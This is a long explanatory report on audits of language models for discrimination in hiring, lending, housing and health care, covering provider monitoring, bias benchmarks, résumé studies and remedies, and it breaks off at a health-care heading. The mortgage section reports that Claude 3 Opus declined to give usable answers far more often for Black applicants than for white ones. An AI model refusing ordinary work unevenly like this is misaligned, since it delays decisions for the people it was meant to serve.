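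Some customers negotiate zero data retention, so the provider stores no prompts or answers after processing a request. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the safety checks compatible with these contracts assess each interaction separately. They could still catch an instruction such as "leave out anyone over 55", but not a difference in scores between groups. OpenAI is testing Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related interactions and sends the company only a narrow safety signal. A similar system could in principle compare scores by group. However, OpenAI presents it as a way to find misuse, and a screening tool may be biased without anyone misusing it.

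Anthropic first took the opposite approach, requiring business customers to accept 30 days of data retention if they wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). It backed down in September 2026 after companies objected (Willing, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, 2026). Anthropic now offers eligible customers a temporary zero-retention option for its Fable models while it introduces a replacement system, though its real-time classifiers still check all traffic. Customers who objected to 30 days of retention for security are unlikely to accept several years of it for fairness statistics.

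Anthropic applies its usage policy to customers who reach Claude through a cloud company, but the safety runs that Tamkin and colleagues described covered only Claude.ai and part of the traffic on Anthropic's own API. They would not have included a vendor that bought Claude through Amazon's cloud. The provider of an open-weight model has nothing to monitor, because no requests reach it.

The provider may not know that a product screens résumés. OpenAI used to require developers to register their applications, but in November 2022 it replaced that requirement with automated and manual monitoring.

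### No published case of enforcement

No provider appears to have published a case from 2025 or 2026 in which it warned a customer or closed their account for discriminating in hiring, lending or housing.

Published ban totals don't show why accounts were banned. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. Users filed 398,000 appeals in that period, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. Some of the bans may have been for discrimination, but nobody outside the company can tell. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives figures for government requests and child safety, and links to its EU reports. The threat reports that both companies published in 2025 dealt mostly with hacking, fraud and influence campaigns.

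EU law requires a more detailed breakdown for some online services. The report that DuckDuckGo (2026) filed for its VPN service shows that the standard template lists discrimination under "Illegal or harmful speech", so a figure there would mostly count offensive content. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT among the services covered, but not the API. Its scope would therefore include a recruiter who pasted résumés into ChatGPT but not a vendor's screener built on the API.

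A vendor therefore has no public example of what a provider treats as a breach of its discrimination rules. That weakens the deterrent, even if the provider enforces those rules privately.

### What providers test before release

Providers have better evidence about their models than about their customers. In December 2023, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic published *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They used a model to write 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan or offer someone a job. They then varied the person across nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which gave 135 versions of each decision, or 9,450 prompts. A second set of prompts used names to signal race and gender instead of stating them.

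Without special instructions, Claude 2 tended to favour women and non-white people over otherwise identical white men, and to disfavour people over 60. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal, or that it must ignore demographic information, greatly reduced these differences. The study tested a model that is now old, although Anthropic (2025) still linked to it when describing its work on discrimination. The study's fictional applicants were also much simpler than real ones, with short, tidy descriptions and no messy career histories.

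OpenAI's main study, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou et al., October 2024), replayed real ChatGPT requests with different user names and used a model to look for harmful stereotypes in the differences between responses. Such stereotypes appeared in roughly 0.1% of cases overall, and in about 1% for an older model on some tasks. They were most common in stories and other long, open-ended answers. The grading model agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time about gender, but less often about race.

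This method shows that a provider can measure group differences in real traffic without staff reading the conversations. But the researchers studied the names of ChatGPT users, while in hiring the person at risk is the applicant, whose name is in a document the user uploads. The researchers drew that distinction and did not test résumé screening.

#### The benchmark in system cards

A system card is a provider's published report on a new model's abilities and risks. In several cards, providers test for bias with the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which Parrish and colleagues introduced in 2022. A typical question describes a grandfather and grandson outside a shop trying to book a taxi by phone, and asks which of them was uncomfortable with the phone. The ambiguous version doesn't include enough information to tell, so the right answer is that nobody can know. The other version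 includes the answer, which may confirm or contradict the stereotype that older people struggle with technology.

For questions whose text gives the answer, the bias score is:

$$s = 2 \times \frac{\text{answers that match the stereotype}}{\text{answers that name a person}} - 1$$

A model with no lean scores 0, and one that always follows the stereotype scores 1, or 100%. For ambiguous questions, the benchmark calculates $s$ in the same way and multiplies it by the share of wrong answers:

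$$s_{\text{ambiguous}} = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times s$$

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, reported 99.8% accuracy and a bias score of 0.21% on ambiguous questions. On questions where the text gave the answer, accuracy was 91.1% and the bias score was −0.60%, a very slight lean against stereotypes. These are good results, but the bias score on ambiguous questions is low mainly because the model made so few errors. Only about 0.2% of answers were wrong, so the score could not go much above 0.2% even if every wrong answer followed the stereotype. If Anthropic used the usual formula, nearly all the wrong answers did follow it.

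OpenAI used the same benchmark for GPT-5 in August 2025. Its reasoning model did about as well as the earlier o3 on ambiguous questions and slightly worse on unambiguous ones. The benchmark was published in 2022, so newer models may also have been trained on its questions.

#### Why a model that passes can still discriminate

BBQ tests whether a model draws conclusions about a person without evidence. Scoring a résumé instead requires the model to weigh many pieces of evidence, so a model could answer every BBQ question correctly and still give slightly lower scores to graduates of historically Black colleges.

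It could also treat every group identically and carry out an unfair rule. Suppose a screener advances 20% of applicants without a career gap and nobody with one, and that 30% of the women and 10% of the men have a gap. If the applicants are otherwise equally strong, the selection rates are:

$$\text{women: } 0.7 \times 20\% = 14\% \qquad\qquad \text{men: } 0.9 \times 20\% = 18\%$$

The impact ratio is 0.78, below the four-fifths threshold, but a test that changed only the names would show no disparity. The gap comes from the instruction and the applicant pool, which the provider does not have when it tests the model before release.

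### Proposals to close the gap

A provider's contract could require any vendor with a hiring, lending or housing product to run paired tests, calculate impact ratios from real applications where it has them, and keep the results for inspection. The vendor is well placed to do this because it controls the instructions and can often pool results from many employers. The provider would not need to collect applicants' data. The cost would fall hardest on small vendors, and some might move to an open model with no such requirement. New York City's experience suggests that a duty achieves little if companies decide for themselves whether it applies and nobody checks.

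Under outcome reporting, employers would send the provider the number of people in each group who applied, advanced and were hired. The provider could then compare results across hundreds of employers and notice if a new version of its model had widened a gap between groups. This is the only proposal here that would give the provider evidence about real decisions, but it also poses the greatest privacy risk. If a vacancy has one disabled applicant, a table of results by disability reveals what happened to that person. Leaving small groups out of the tables protects their members but removes evidence about the groups for which it is already scarcest. Many employers would resist or report selectively, because claimants could use the records in court. Providers also have reason to hesitate, because knowing about a customer's discrimination can make them easier to sue.

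Outside researchers could ask questions that providers avoid. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only aggregate results but could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. A team at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the released data and failed.

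The pilot could not have examined a résumé screener because it excluded all data from business and API customers. This exclusion may not be permanent, since Anthropic (2026) already uses anonymised transcripts from its API for economic research. Anthropic also found the pilot slow and demanding to run, and researchers have trouble noticing when the model misclassifies conversations they cannot read.

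Aggregate data can also expose private details. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) and *CanaryBench* (2026) study how such details can leak from Clio-style summaries. *Urania* (2025) points out that Clio's exact level of protection is hard to define, and proposes an alternative based on differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no one person's data can noticeably change the result. This noise has little effect on a total over a million conversations, but it could hide a six-point gap among 200 applicants.

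EU law may let outsiders examine ChatGPT. The European Commission classified it as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). Services in that class must assess risks to fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. They must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to some data. Outlook Business reports that OpenAI has four months to comply, so these duties should begin around the end of December. They don't cover products that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

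A more modest option would avoid most of the privacy problems because it uses no real applicant's data. The provider could run a vendor's standing instructions on fictitious résumés, changing names, graduation dates and career gaps one at a time, and repeat the test before each new model version. The provider would need to know which of its customers screen people, and the vendor would have to share its instructions, which it may regard as a trade secret. The results might show, for example, that a career gap lowers an applicant's score by eight points, but only the employer's own records could show how many women lost an interview because of it.

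## What have tests of language models in hiring found?

Since 2024, researchers have given language models many thousands of job applications that differed only in signs of race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. Nearly all of these studies are model audits, in which researchers write the prompts and send them straight to the model, with no vendor's product or real vacancy involved. The results therefore can't show how many people lost an interview.

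The oldest models often favoured white applicants. Most newer ones show small gaps when only a name indicates an applicant's race or sex, and those gaps usually favour women and Black applicants. Models still tend to mark applicants down for dialect or disability, and the penalty for dialect can be very large.

### Early tests

In March 2024, three Bloomberg journalists published a test of GPT-3.5, then OpenAI's most widely used model. They had it rank eight near-identical résumés thousands of times, using hundreds of names and four jobs, according to the project's files, Bloomberg's *2024 openai gpt hiring racial discrimination* (2024). ZDNET reported that résumés with names common among Black Americans tended to rank at the bottom, and that GPT-4 also showed clear preferences. The gaps were large enough to fail the usual benchmarks for job discrimination, according to the journalists' summary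 in FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024).

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, treated screening as a search problem. They used embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. Résumés ranked higher the closer their numbers were to those of the job description. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* counts 27 tests for gender bias across three models and nine occupations, with women's names favored in only 3. White-associated names were favored in 85% of the comparisons by race. Embedding models usually lack much of the training that teaches chatbots to avoid offensive answers, which may be one reason for the size of these gaps.

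Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found the opposite in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), which used the résumés and video interviews of 801 people who had applied to teach in a large Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, and asked eight models for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above white ones. The later journal version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), calls the preference slight and suggests that it comes from developers' attempts to correct bias.

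### Larger tests in 2025

An, Huang, Lin and Tai had five models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. They assigned experience, education and skills at random, so any consistent gap had to come from the names. Their VoxDev article, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models scored women above men, and most scored Black men below white men. GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points higher than white men, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. A test of race alone would have shown little difference, because the higher scores for Black women nearly offset the lower scores for Black men.

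Such small differences matter only near a cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80 points, about 35% of applicants would pass. Black men would pass 1.4 percentage points less often than white men, and Black women 1.7 points more often. If 35% is also the rate for white men, the impact ratio of Black men to Black women is about 0.92, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

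*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026; first circulated in 2025) tested how 22 models choose between two job candidates. Each model received a job description and two résumés, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, and then the same pair with the names swapped. The models chose the candidate with the woman's name in 56.9% of 30,800 decisions, according to Kickresume's *Optimize your gender for ChatGPT*. That gives men an impact ratio of 0.76, which would fail the four-fifths rule.

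Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, suspected that existing tests were too simple. With plain prompts that told the model not to discriminate, racial gaps in four open models stayed below 2 percentage points. They then kept the anti-bias instructions but added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. The gap in Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. With material from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points.

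All of these gaps favoured Black applicants over white ones, and the same prompts favoured women over men. Meta's page included phrases such as "people from all backgrounds", but gaps of similar size remained when the researchers deleted them. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the gaps. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. An employer can't defend such gaps by arguing that they help groups that were disadvantaged in the past, because Title VII protects white and male applicants too.

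### Studies from 2026

For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan copied the design of a large field experiment on human recruiters. They asked 14 models whether to call back applicants for entry-level jobs, using 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name sounded Black or white. GPT-3.5 called back applicants with white-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap in the human experiment. The other 13 models, all released in 2024 or later, showed either no clear gap or a gap of at most 3.0 points in favour of Black-sounding names.

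The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of twelve later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex. The paper describes a reversal between generations, but only one of the models it tested dates from 2023, so it is much better evidence about recent models than about the older generation.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable gap after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants overall, and they shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than white applicants, a gap that chance could easily explain. This is good evidence that names alone have little effect under plain prompts. However, the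 study used only 12 base résumés and left out the kind of company details that had brought the bias back in Karvonen and Marks's tests.

Models of similar age can still differ in whether their scores vary with the candidate's name. *Can AI Judge You?* tested US names on four open models and detected score gaps in only one, Nemotron-3-Ultra. That model gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. A vendor that switches to a cheaper open model could introduce a gap like this even if it keeps the same prompt.

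Models still favored men when estimating pay. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five models by asking them to estimate a salary for each of twelve versions of 2,484 résumés. Every model estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by about 1% to 2.8%. GPT-4o-mini's average difference was $899.

However, the male and female versions also described the candidates differently, using words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the researchers changed only the name, title and pronouns on 300 résumés, three of four models still gave men more if told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but only one did if told to act as a senior expert. Wording therefore explains much of the original gap. At least two of the models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, were old by the time the study appeared.

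### Dialect, disability, age and caste

Most audits signal race with a name, probably because names are easy to swap. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested both names and dialect on 19 models from nine organisations. In the first experiment, the models read short biographies and answered yes-or-no questions, including whether the person seemed hireable. All 19 answered yes more often for Black names than for white ones, by 3 percentage points on average. The difference for Arab names was nearly 8 points.

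In the second experiment, the models read short self-introductions that had the same content but were written in either standard American English or African American English. All 19 models rated the writers of African American English less hireable, by 30 points on average. The gap in ratings of how professional the writers sounded was 77 points. A vendor that tested only names would have concluded that its model slightly favoured Black applicants. Törnberg suggests that developers have mainly corrected the bias that outsiders can most easily test for.

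The dialect result comes from only 15 pairs of introductions, and the experiment had no informal version in standard English, so part of the penalty may be for informality. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) also found a dialect penalty in tests using tweets, and telling the models which dialect they were reading increased it. Few people write résumés the way they write tweets, so the risk is greater in chat interviews and in transcripts of spoken answers.

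*The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) found that models consistently preferred candidates who stated on a disclosure form that they had no disability, even to equally qualified candidates who declined to answer. An employer can avoid this problem by keeping the form away from the model, but not if the résumé itself contains the information. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Glazko and colleagues in which adding disability-related awards to a résumé lowered its rank with GPT-4, although an award would normally help.

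Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ABLEIST*, combined disability with gender, nationality and caste in 2,820 hiring scenarios. They checked the output of six models for harmful language, such as treating a disabled candidate as a token or an inspiration. Some of these harms, especially tokenism, increased sharply when the candidate also belonged to a marginalised caste or gender. A recruiter who reads patronising praise in a candidate summary may take the candidate less seriously, even if the praise may not prevent an interview.

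Researchers have tested much less for age bias, although it is the main issue in *Mobley v. Workday*. A fair test is hard to design because an older applicant with the same work history as a 25-year-old has decades missing from their résumé, and adding jobs to fill the gap changes their qualifications. Anthropic's 2023 study found that Claude 2 tended to disfavour people over 60. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan found that ChatGPT assumed women were younger and less experienced when it wrote résumés, and rated older men higher. Neither study is enough to estimate confidently how a current screening tool treats a 58-year-old woman.

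Studies from India disagree about both caste and sex. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb compared scores for résumés for Indian jobs with surnames from the constitutionally protected Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes against scores for résumés with other surnames. The average scores did not differ significantly. In extreme cases picked out afterwards, pairs of names got scores more than 20 points apart, in both directions. The paper cites a 2025 study by Zaveri and Shah in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often.

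Another Indian study, *Are Open Source Hiring Bots Biased Toward Men*, contradicts Rozado's finding that models prefer women. The researchers asked six mid-sized open models to choose between equally qualified men and women, using 332,044 job advertisements from a government portal. It found that women got fewer callbacks, especially for better-paid jobs. The Register's *Open source AI models favor men for hiring, study finds* (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that most of the models steered women towards "lower-wage roles".

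### Why do the results point in opposite directions?

| Study | Task for the model | Signal | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | Rank eight résumés | Name | Groups other than Black Americans |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Match résumés to a job description | Name | White people; men more often than women |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate one application | Name, pronouns | Women; minority applicants |
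| VoxDev | Score one résumé | Name | Women; white men over Black men |
| Rozado | Choose between two résumés | First name | Women |
| Karvonen and Marks | Accept or reject, with company details | Name, pronouns, college | Black people; women |
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | Accept or reject | Name | White people and men with GPT-3.5; later, nobody or the reverse |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Rate, decide or rank | Name | No reliable difference |
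| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | Name, pronouns, wording | Men |
| Törnberg | Answer questions about a text | Name or dialect | Minority names; writers of standard English |

Newer models seem to differ from older ones, but that can't fully explain why the studies disagree, because their results conflict even for GPT-3.5. It ranked Black names low in Bloomberg's test, rated women and minority applicants higher in Gaebler's, favoured women but penalised Black men in An's, and favoured white people and men in Gao's. Some of the disagreement may arise because OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, and the rest probably comes from how the researchers asked the model to assess applicants.

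In a single study, Rozado found that models clearly preferred women when they had to choose between two résumés, but scored women only negligibly higher when they rated each résumé alone. A forced choice magnifies a weak preference because a difference of a tenth of a point is enough to decide between two otherwise equal candidates.

Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this by allowing ties. But a hospital with 40 interview slots can't leave every candidate tied, so its choice between candidates near the cut-off is closer to Rozado's forced choice.

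The effect of list order also varies between models. Most of the models Rozado tested tended to pick the résumé listed first, as did those Vohra and Ravikiran tested, but the models in *Can AI Judge You?* tended to pick the second. Two of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra, picked the stronger of two résumés less than half the time when it came first. An audit that always lists the men first could therefore overstate or understate a preference for men, depending on the model.

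A test can make a model look fair if the résumés only weakly signal the applicant's group. Keita and colleagues asked four models to guess each applicant's group from the full résumé. The models almost always recognised the Black, Arab, Asian and Hispanic versions, but identified only 48% of the Native American ones. An employer that found no penalty for the Native American versions would therefore learn little about how the model treats applicants it recognises as Native American.

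Small changes to the prompt can also create or remove a gap. Asking GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to reason before deciding removed the racial gap that adding Meta's company details had caused. Adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The wording of the job advertisement may also affect results. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which tests models in a Japanese setting, cites earlier work in which ChatGPT's evaluations reflected the gendered language of the job description.

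The choice of cut-off score can also reverse a result. When Gaebler and colleagues compared the original applicants, women and minorities were more likely to get a 5 from GPT-3.5. If a 4 also counted as a pass, white applicants did better, and if 3s counted too, the groups were nearly equal. The sample was too small to draw firm conclusions from any one of these figures, but an employer's choice of cut-off could change the result in the same way.

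### Attempted remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks found that this worked in simple prompts but failed once they added realistic details. When Gaebler and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to follow the EEOC's guidelines, its preferences hardly changed. An instruction is still worth including, but vendors should test it in the full prompt their customers will use.

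Removing names eliminates differences that the names themselves cause. When Rozado replaced names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", the models chose men and women equally often. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and colleges from the real applications, but the impact ratios changed little. Software could still predict race and sex quite accurately from what was left, such as past jobs and ways of speaking. The remaining gaps could also have reflected real differences in qualifications, which removing names isn't meant to change.

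*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to copies without them. Some models scored the named résumés lower and others scored them higher, for both men and women. A vendor that hides names should therefore hide them in every file, because an applicant whose name was left in could gain or lose points for it.

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the model's internal representations of race and sex. While a model reads, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers collected activations for texts about, say, Black people and white people, and averaged each group. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction that stands for race inside the model. As the model reads a new résumé, the method moves every activation to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

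$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Here $v$ is the original activation, $u$ is the race direction scaled to length 1, and $b$ is the midpoint. The product $v \cdot u$ measures how far the activation lies along the race direction. If that product is 5 for some name and the midpoint is 2, the method subtracts 3 along that direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. It does the same for sex.

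| Remedy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral labels instead of names (Rozado) | Women win 56.9% of choices | Equal |
| Names, pronouns and colleges removed (Gaebler and colleagues) | Gaps at the higher cut-offs | Little change |
| Internal editing, with company details (Karvonen and Marks) | Racial gap of up to 11 points | Below 2.5 points |
| Internal editing, with race shown by college or a highly selective employer (Karvonen and Marks) | Racial gap of up to 7.6 points | Below 2.5 points |

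Internal editing has the best results of the three, and it worked even when the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network. It modestly lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B, the model it affected most.

But the method requires access to the model's internals. A vendor can use it on an open model, but a vendor that rents Claude or GPT would need the provider to apply it. The study covered only Black and white applicants, and men and women. Editing the model also would not remove the effect of a neutral rule such as "no unexplained gaps".

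### Hiring tools in use

There is much less evidence about finished products. The best-known case is older than today's language models. In 2018, reporters revealed that Amazon had built a résumé-ranking tool that learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club".

The closest thing to a product audit is a vendor's study of its own software. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), Eightfold AI, the defendant in the *Kistler* case, compared its Match Score with general-purpose models on about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs. The lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.957 with Match Score and 0.809 or less with the best of the general models. Eightfold's software masks personal information before scoring, so the gaps probably came from the rest of the résumé. The company had an interest in this result, and it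 ran the general models without the adjustments a competing vendor would make, which favored its own product.

The largest published dataset on outcomes in real hiring is still the one from pymetrics. Its software scored applicants on games, so the data don't show how often a language model has a disparate effect.

The number of employers that screen applicants with language models is also unclear. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024) gives an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies automate some part of hiring, but that would include companies that only automate interview scheduling. An and colleagues cite a 2023 figure that more than half of US companies were investing in AI recruiting tools, which doesn't specify language models or screening either. Some hiring products certainly use language models. *Can AI Judge You?* describes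 tools from Greenhouse and LinkedIn that use them to extract skills from résumés or assess candidates against a recruiter's requirements.

Nobody can convert an audit into a number of lost jobs without better figures. In one attempt, published by VoxDev, An and colleagues estimate that biased scoring could affect about 150,000 Black men in the United States. They assume that AI screens applicants for entry-level jobs across the whole labour force, that the cut-off is 80 points, and that the AI has the same biases as GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced.

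## What is the evidence in credit, housing, health care and public services?

Outside hiring, most of the evidence again comes from model audits, so it shows how a model answers a researcher's prompt, not what happened to a borrower or a patient. A health chatbot has also undergone a product audit, which tests a finished tool as customers use it. For credit and health care, there is some outcome evidence, meaning data on real decisions about people, but it concerns older kinds of software.

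As in hiring, a name alone now seems to have little effect on an AI system's answer, but a neighbourhood's racial make-up, a patient's housing or sexual orientation, or the dialect someone writes in can change it a great deal.

### Credit

Mortgage denial rates had a large racial gap before language models existed. In 2023, US lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home-purchase loans, compared with 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants, according to *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, finds that credit scores, debt and other observable risks explain most of the gap. The remaining gap is one or two percentage points, and risk factors missing from the data explain at least some of it.

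*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* examines lending outcomes under conventional automated underwriting, which calculates risk from financial data without using race. It associates this software with smaller racial gaps in who gets a loan and slightly larger gaps in what the loan costs. A lender that replaced the software with a language model could therefore increase racial disparities, even if the model were fairer than a loan officer.

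#### The 2024 mortgage experiment

In the main early model audit, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) tested the leading models of April 2024. They gave each of 1,000 real mortgage applications three different credit scores and labelled the applicant either Black or white. GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher.

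GPT-4 Turbo approved 91% of the applications overall, which implies approval rates of about 95% for white applicants and 87% for Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.91, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. But the model refused about 13% of Black applicants and 5% of white applicants. A lender that approves nearly everyone can pass the four-fifths rule despite a large gap in refusal rates.

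The penalty was larger for weaker applications. For a Black applicant with a credit score of 654 and an average-sized loan, Bowen and colleagues estimated the extra interest at about $35,700 over 30 years. All eight models they tested suggested higher rates for Black applicants. One of them, Claude 3 Opus, gave a usable answer to only 74% of the prompts that described a Black applicant, but to nearly all of those that described a white one. Its responses often cited discomfort with race as a factor. In a real product, unusable answers could make Black applicants wait longer for a decision.

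The higher rates did not reflect a real difference in risk, since Black and white borrowers in a separate set of actual loans fell behind on payments about equally often. When the researchers left race out of the prompt, the gap in suggested rates disappeared after they accounted for credit risk, but it returned when they added the borrower's actual race.

Few lenders would type an applicant's race into a prompt, so the researchers also tried signals that a lender might include. Distinctively Black names lowered approvals by 1.3 points and raised rates by 0.10 points. Rates were 0.06 points higher when the applicant lived in the city with the state's largest Black share of residents than in the city with the smallest. Suggested rates were also 0.17 points higher for 70-year-olds than for 30-year-olds.

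Adding an instruction to "use no bias" to GPT-4 Turbo's prompt eliminated the racial gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law was less effective, removing about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest-rate gap.

#### Later tests

That remedy looks less dependable in newer work. Agarwal and colleagues took 8,373 applications that real lenders had denied, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They gave each application to four small open models twice, once with its own neighbourhood's details and once with those of a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances were the same both times.

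Three of the four models denied the same application more often when it came from a minority neighbourhood. The largest gap was for Llama 3.1 in New York, which denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0% of the same applications from white neighbourhoods, an impact ratio of 0.69 for approvals.

The fourth model, Mistral, would have passed a check of its decisions because its denial rates were almost equal, but the reasons it gave differed. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave "other" as a reason in 51.3% of the minority versions and 7.7% of the white ones. A refused borrower has a right to reasons, but "other" gives them nothing to correct or dispute. Another model, adapted for finance, cited credit history more often in minority neighbourhoods, though the prompt contained no credit history.

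Instructions against bias had mixed results:

| Instruction | Model | Average gap in denials before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the neighbourhood | Llama 3.1 | 12.0 points | 5.6 points |
| Act as a fair-lending examiner | Llama 3.1 | 12.0 points | 14.1 points |
| Be fair and obey credit law | Qwen2.5 | 4.1 points | 6.8 points |

These results probably overstate what a bank would see. The prompts gave the neighbourhood's minority population as a percentage, which a lender has no good reason to do, and they left out credit scores, so the models had less financial information. The researchers also used a chat format that the models were not trained on, which may have made the instructions less effective. They did not test the large commercial models that a lender is more likely to buy.

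Vohra and Ravikiran tested AI models on consumer credit files that differed only in the applicant's name. The models approved 56% of applications, with no reliable difference between groups. When the models instead ranked applicants against each other, the lending test was too imprecise to rule out a small penalty.

A yes-or-no answer can also hide a weak preference. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) therefore measures how strongly a model favours approval for Black and white names, as well as which answer it gives. A preference too weak to change the answers in a simple test could still change the decision for an applicant near the cut-off.

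The studies don't really conflict, because names had a much smaller effect than stated race even in 2024, and the 2026 gaps appeared when researchers described the neighbourhood. Lenders are safest leaving the neighbourhood description out of the prompt, since telling a model to ignore it works only sometimes.

### Housing

The Fair Housing Act covers home loans, so the mortgage results are relevant to housing too. For rentals, the best-documented case is still the lawsuit against SafeRent, which was settled and involved a conventional tenant-screening score, not a language model.

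General complaint figures are of limited help. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) counts 20,805 housing discrimination complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 the year before. More than 55% concerned disability. The total includes complaints to private nonprofit groups and Justice Department cases, but excludes complaints to the federal housing department and to state and local agencies, because the housing department refused to share its data. The Justice Department also refused, so the alliance compiled those cases from the department's public website. The alliance had never met such a refusal in three decades of producing the report.

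The alliance warns that the fall in complaints doesn't necessarily mean discrimination fell. Federal funding cuts forced some local groups to close temporarily and most to reduce services, so fewer people were available to take complaints. Complaint counts by protected characteristic also don't show whether a person or a program turned the renter away.

Chatbots that recommend places to live pose a particular risk of steering, which means directing someone towards or away from an area because of race or another protected characteristic. US law forbids estate agents to do this. A letting website's chatbot could steer renters by suggesting different districts to two users with the same budget. Neither user would see the other's list, but a tester could compare the answers by sending the same request under different names.

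### Health care

There are sometimes good medical reasons to treat patients differently by sex or race. A doctor who sees a 25-year-old with stomach pain should consider pregnancy if the patient is a woman, and sickle cell disease is far more common among Black Americans than white Americans. Auditors of a medical model therefore have to check whether the patient's identity changes the likely illness, or the benefit of a treatment, enough to explain the difference in the model's advice.

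A model can also exaggerate a real difference between groups. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* compared the patients in 36,000 cases written by OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, covering 18 conditions, with published US statistics. The racial mix differed significantly from those statistics for all 18 conditions, and both models typically made too many of the patients Black. A medical student who learned from these cases could come to suspect some diseases too readily in Black patients and miss them in other patients.

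#### Emergency cases with changed identities

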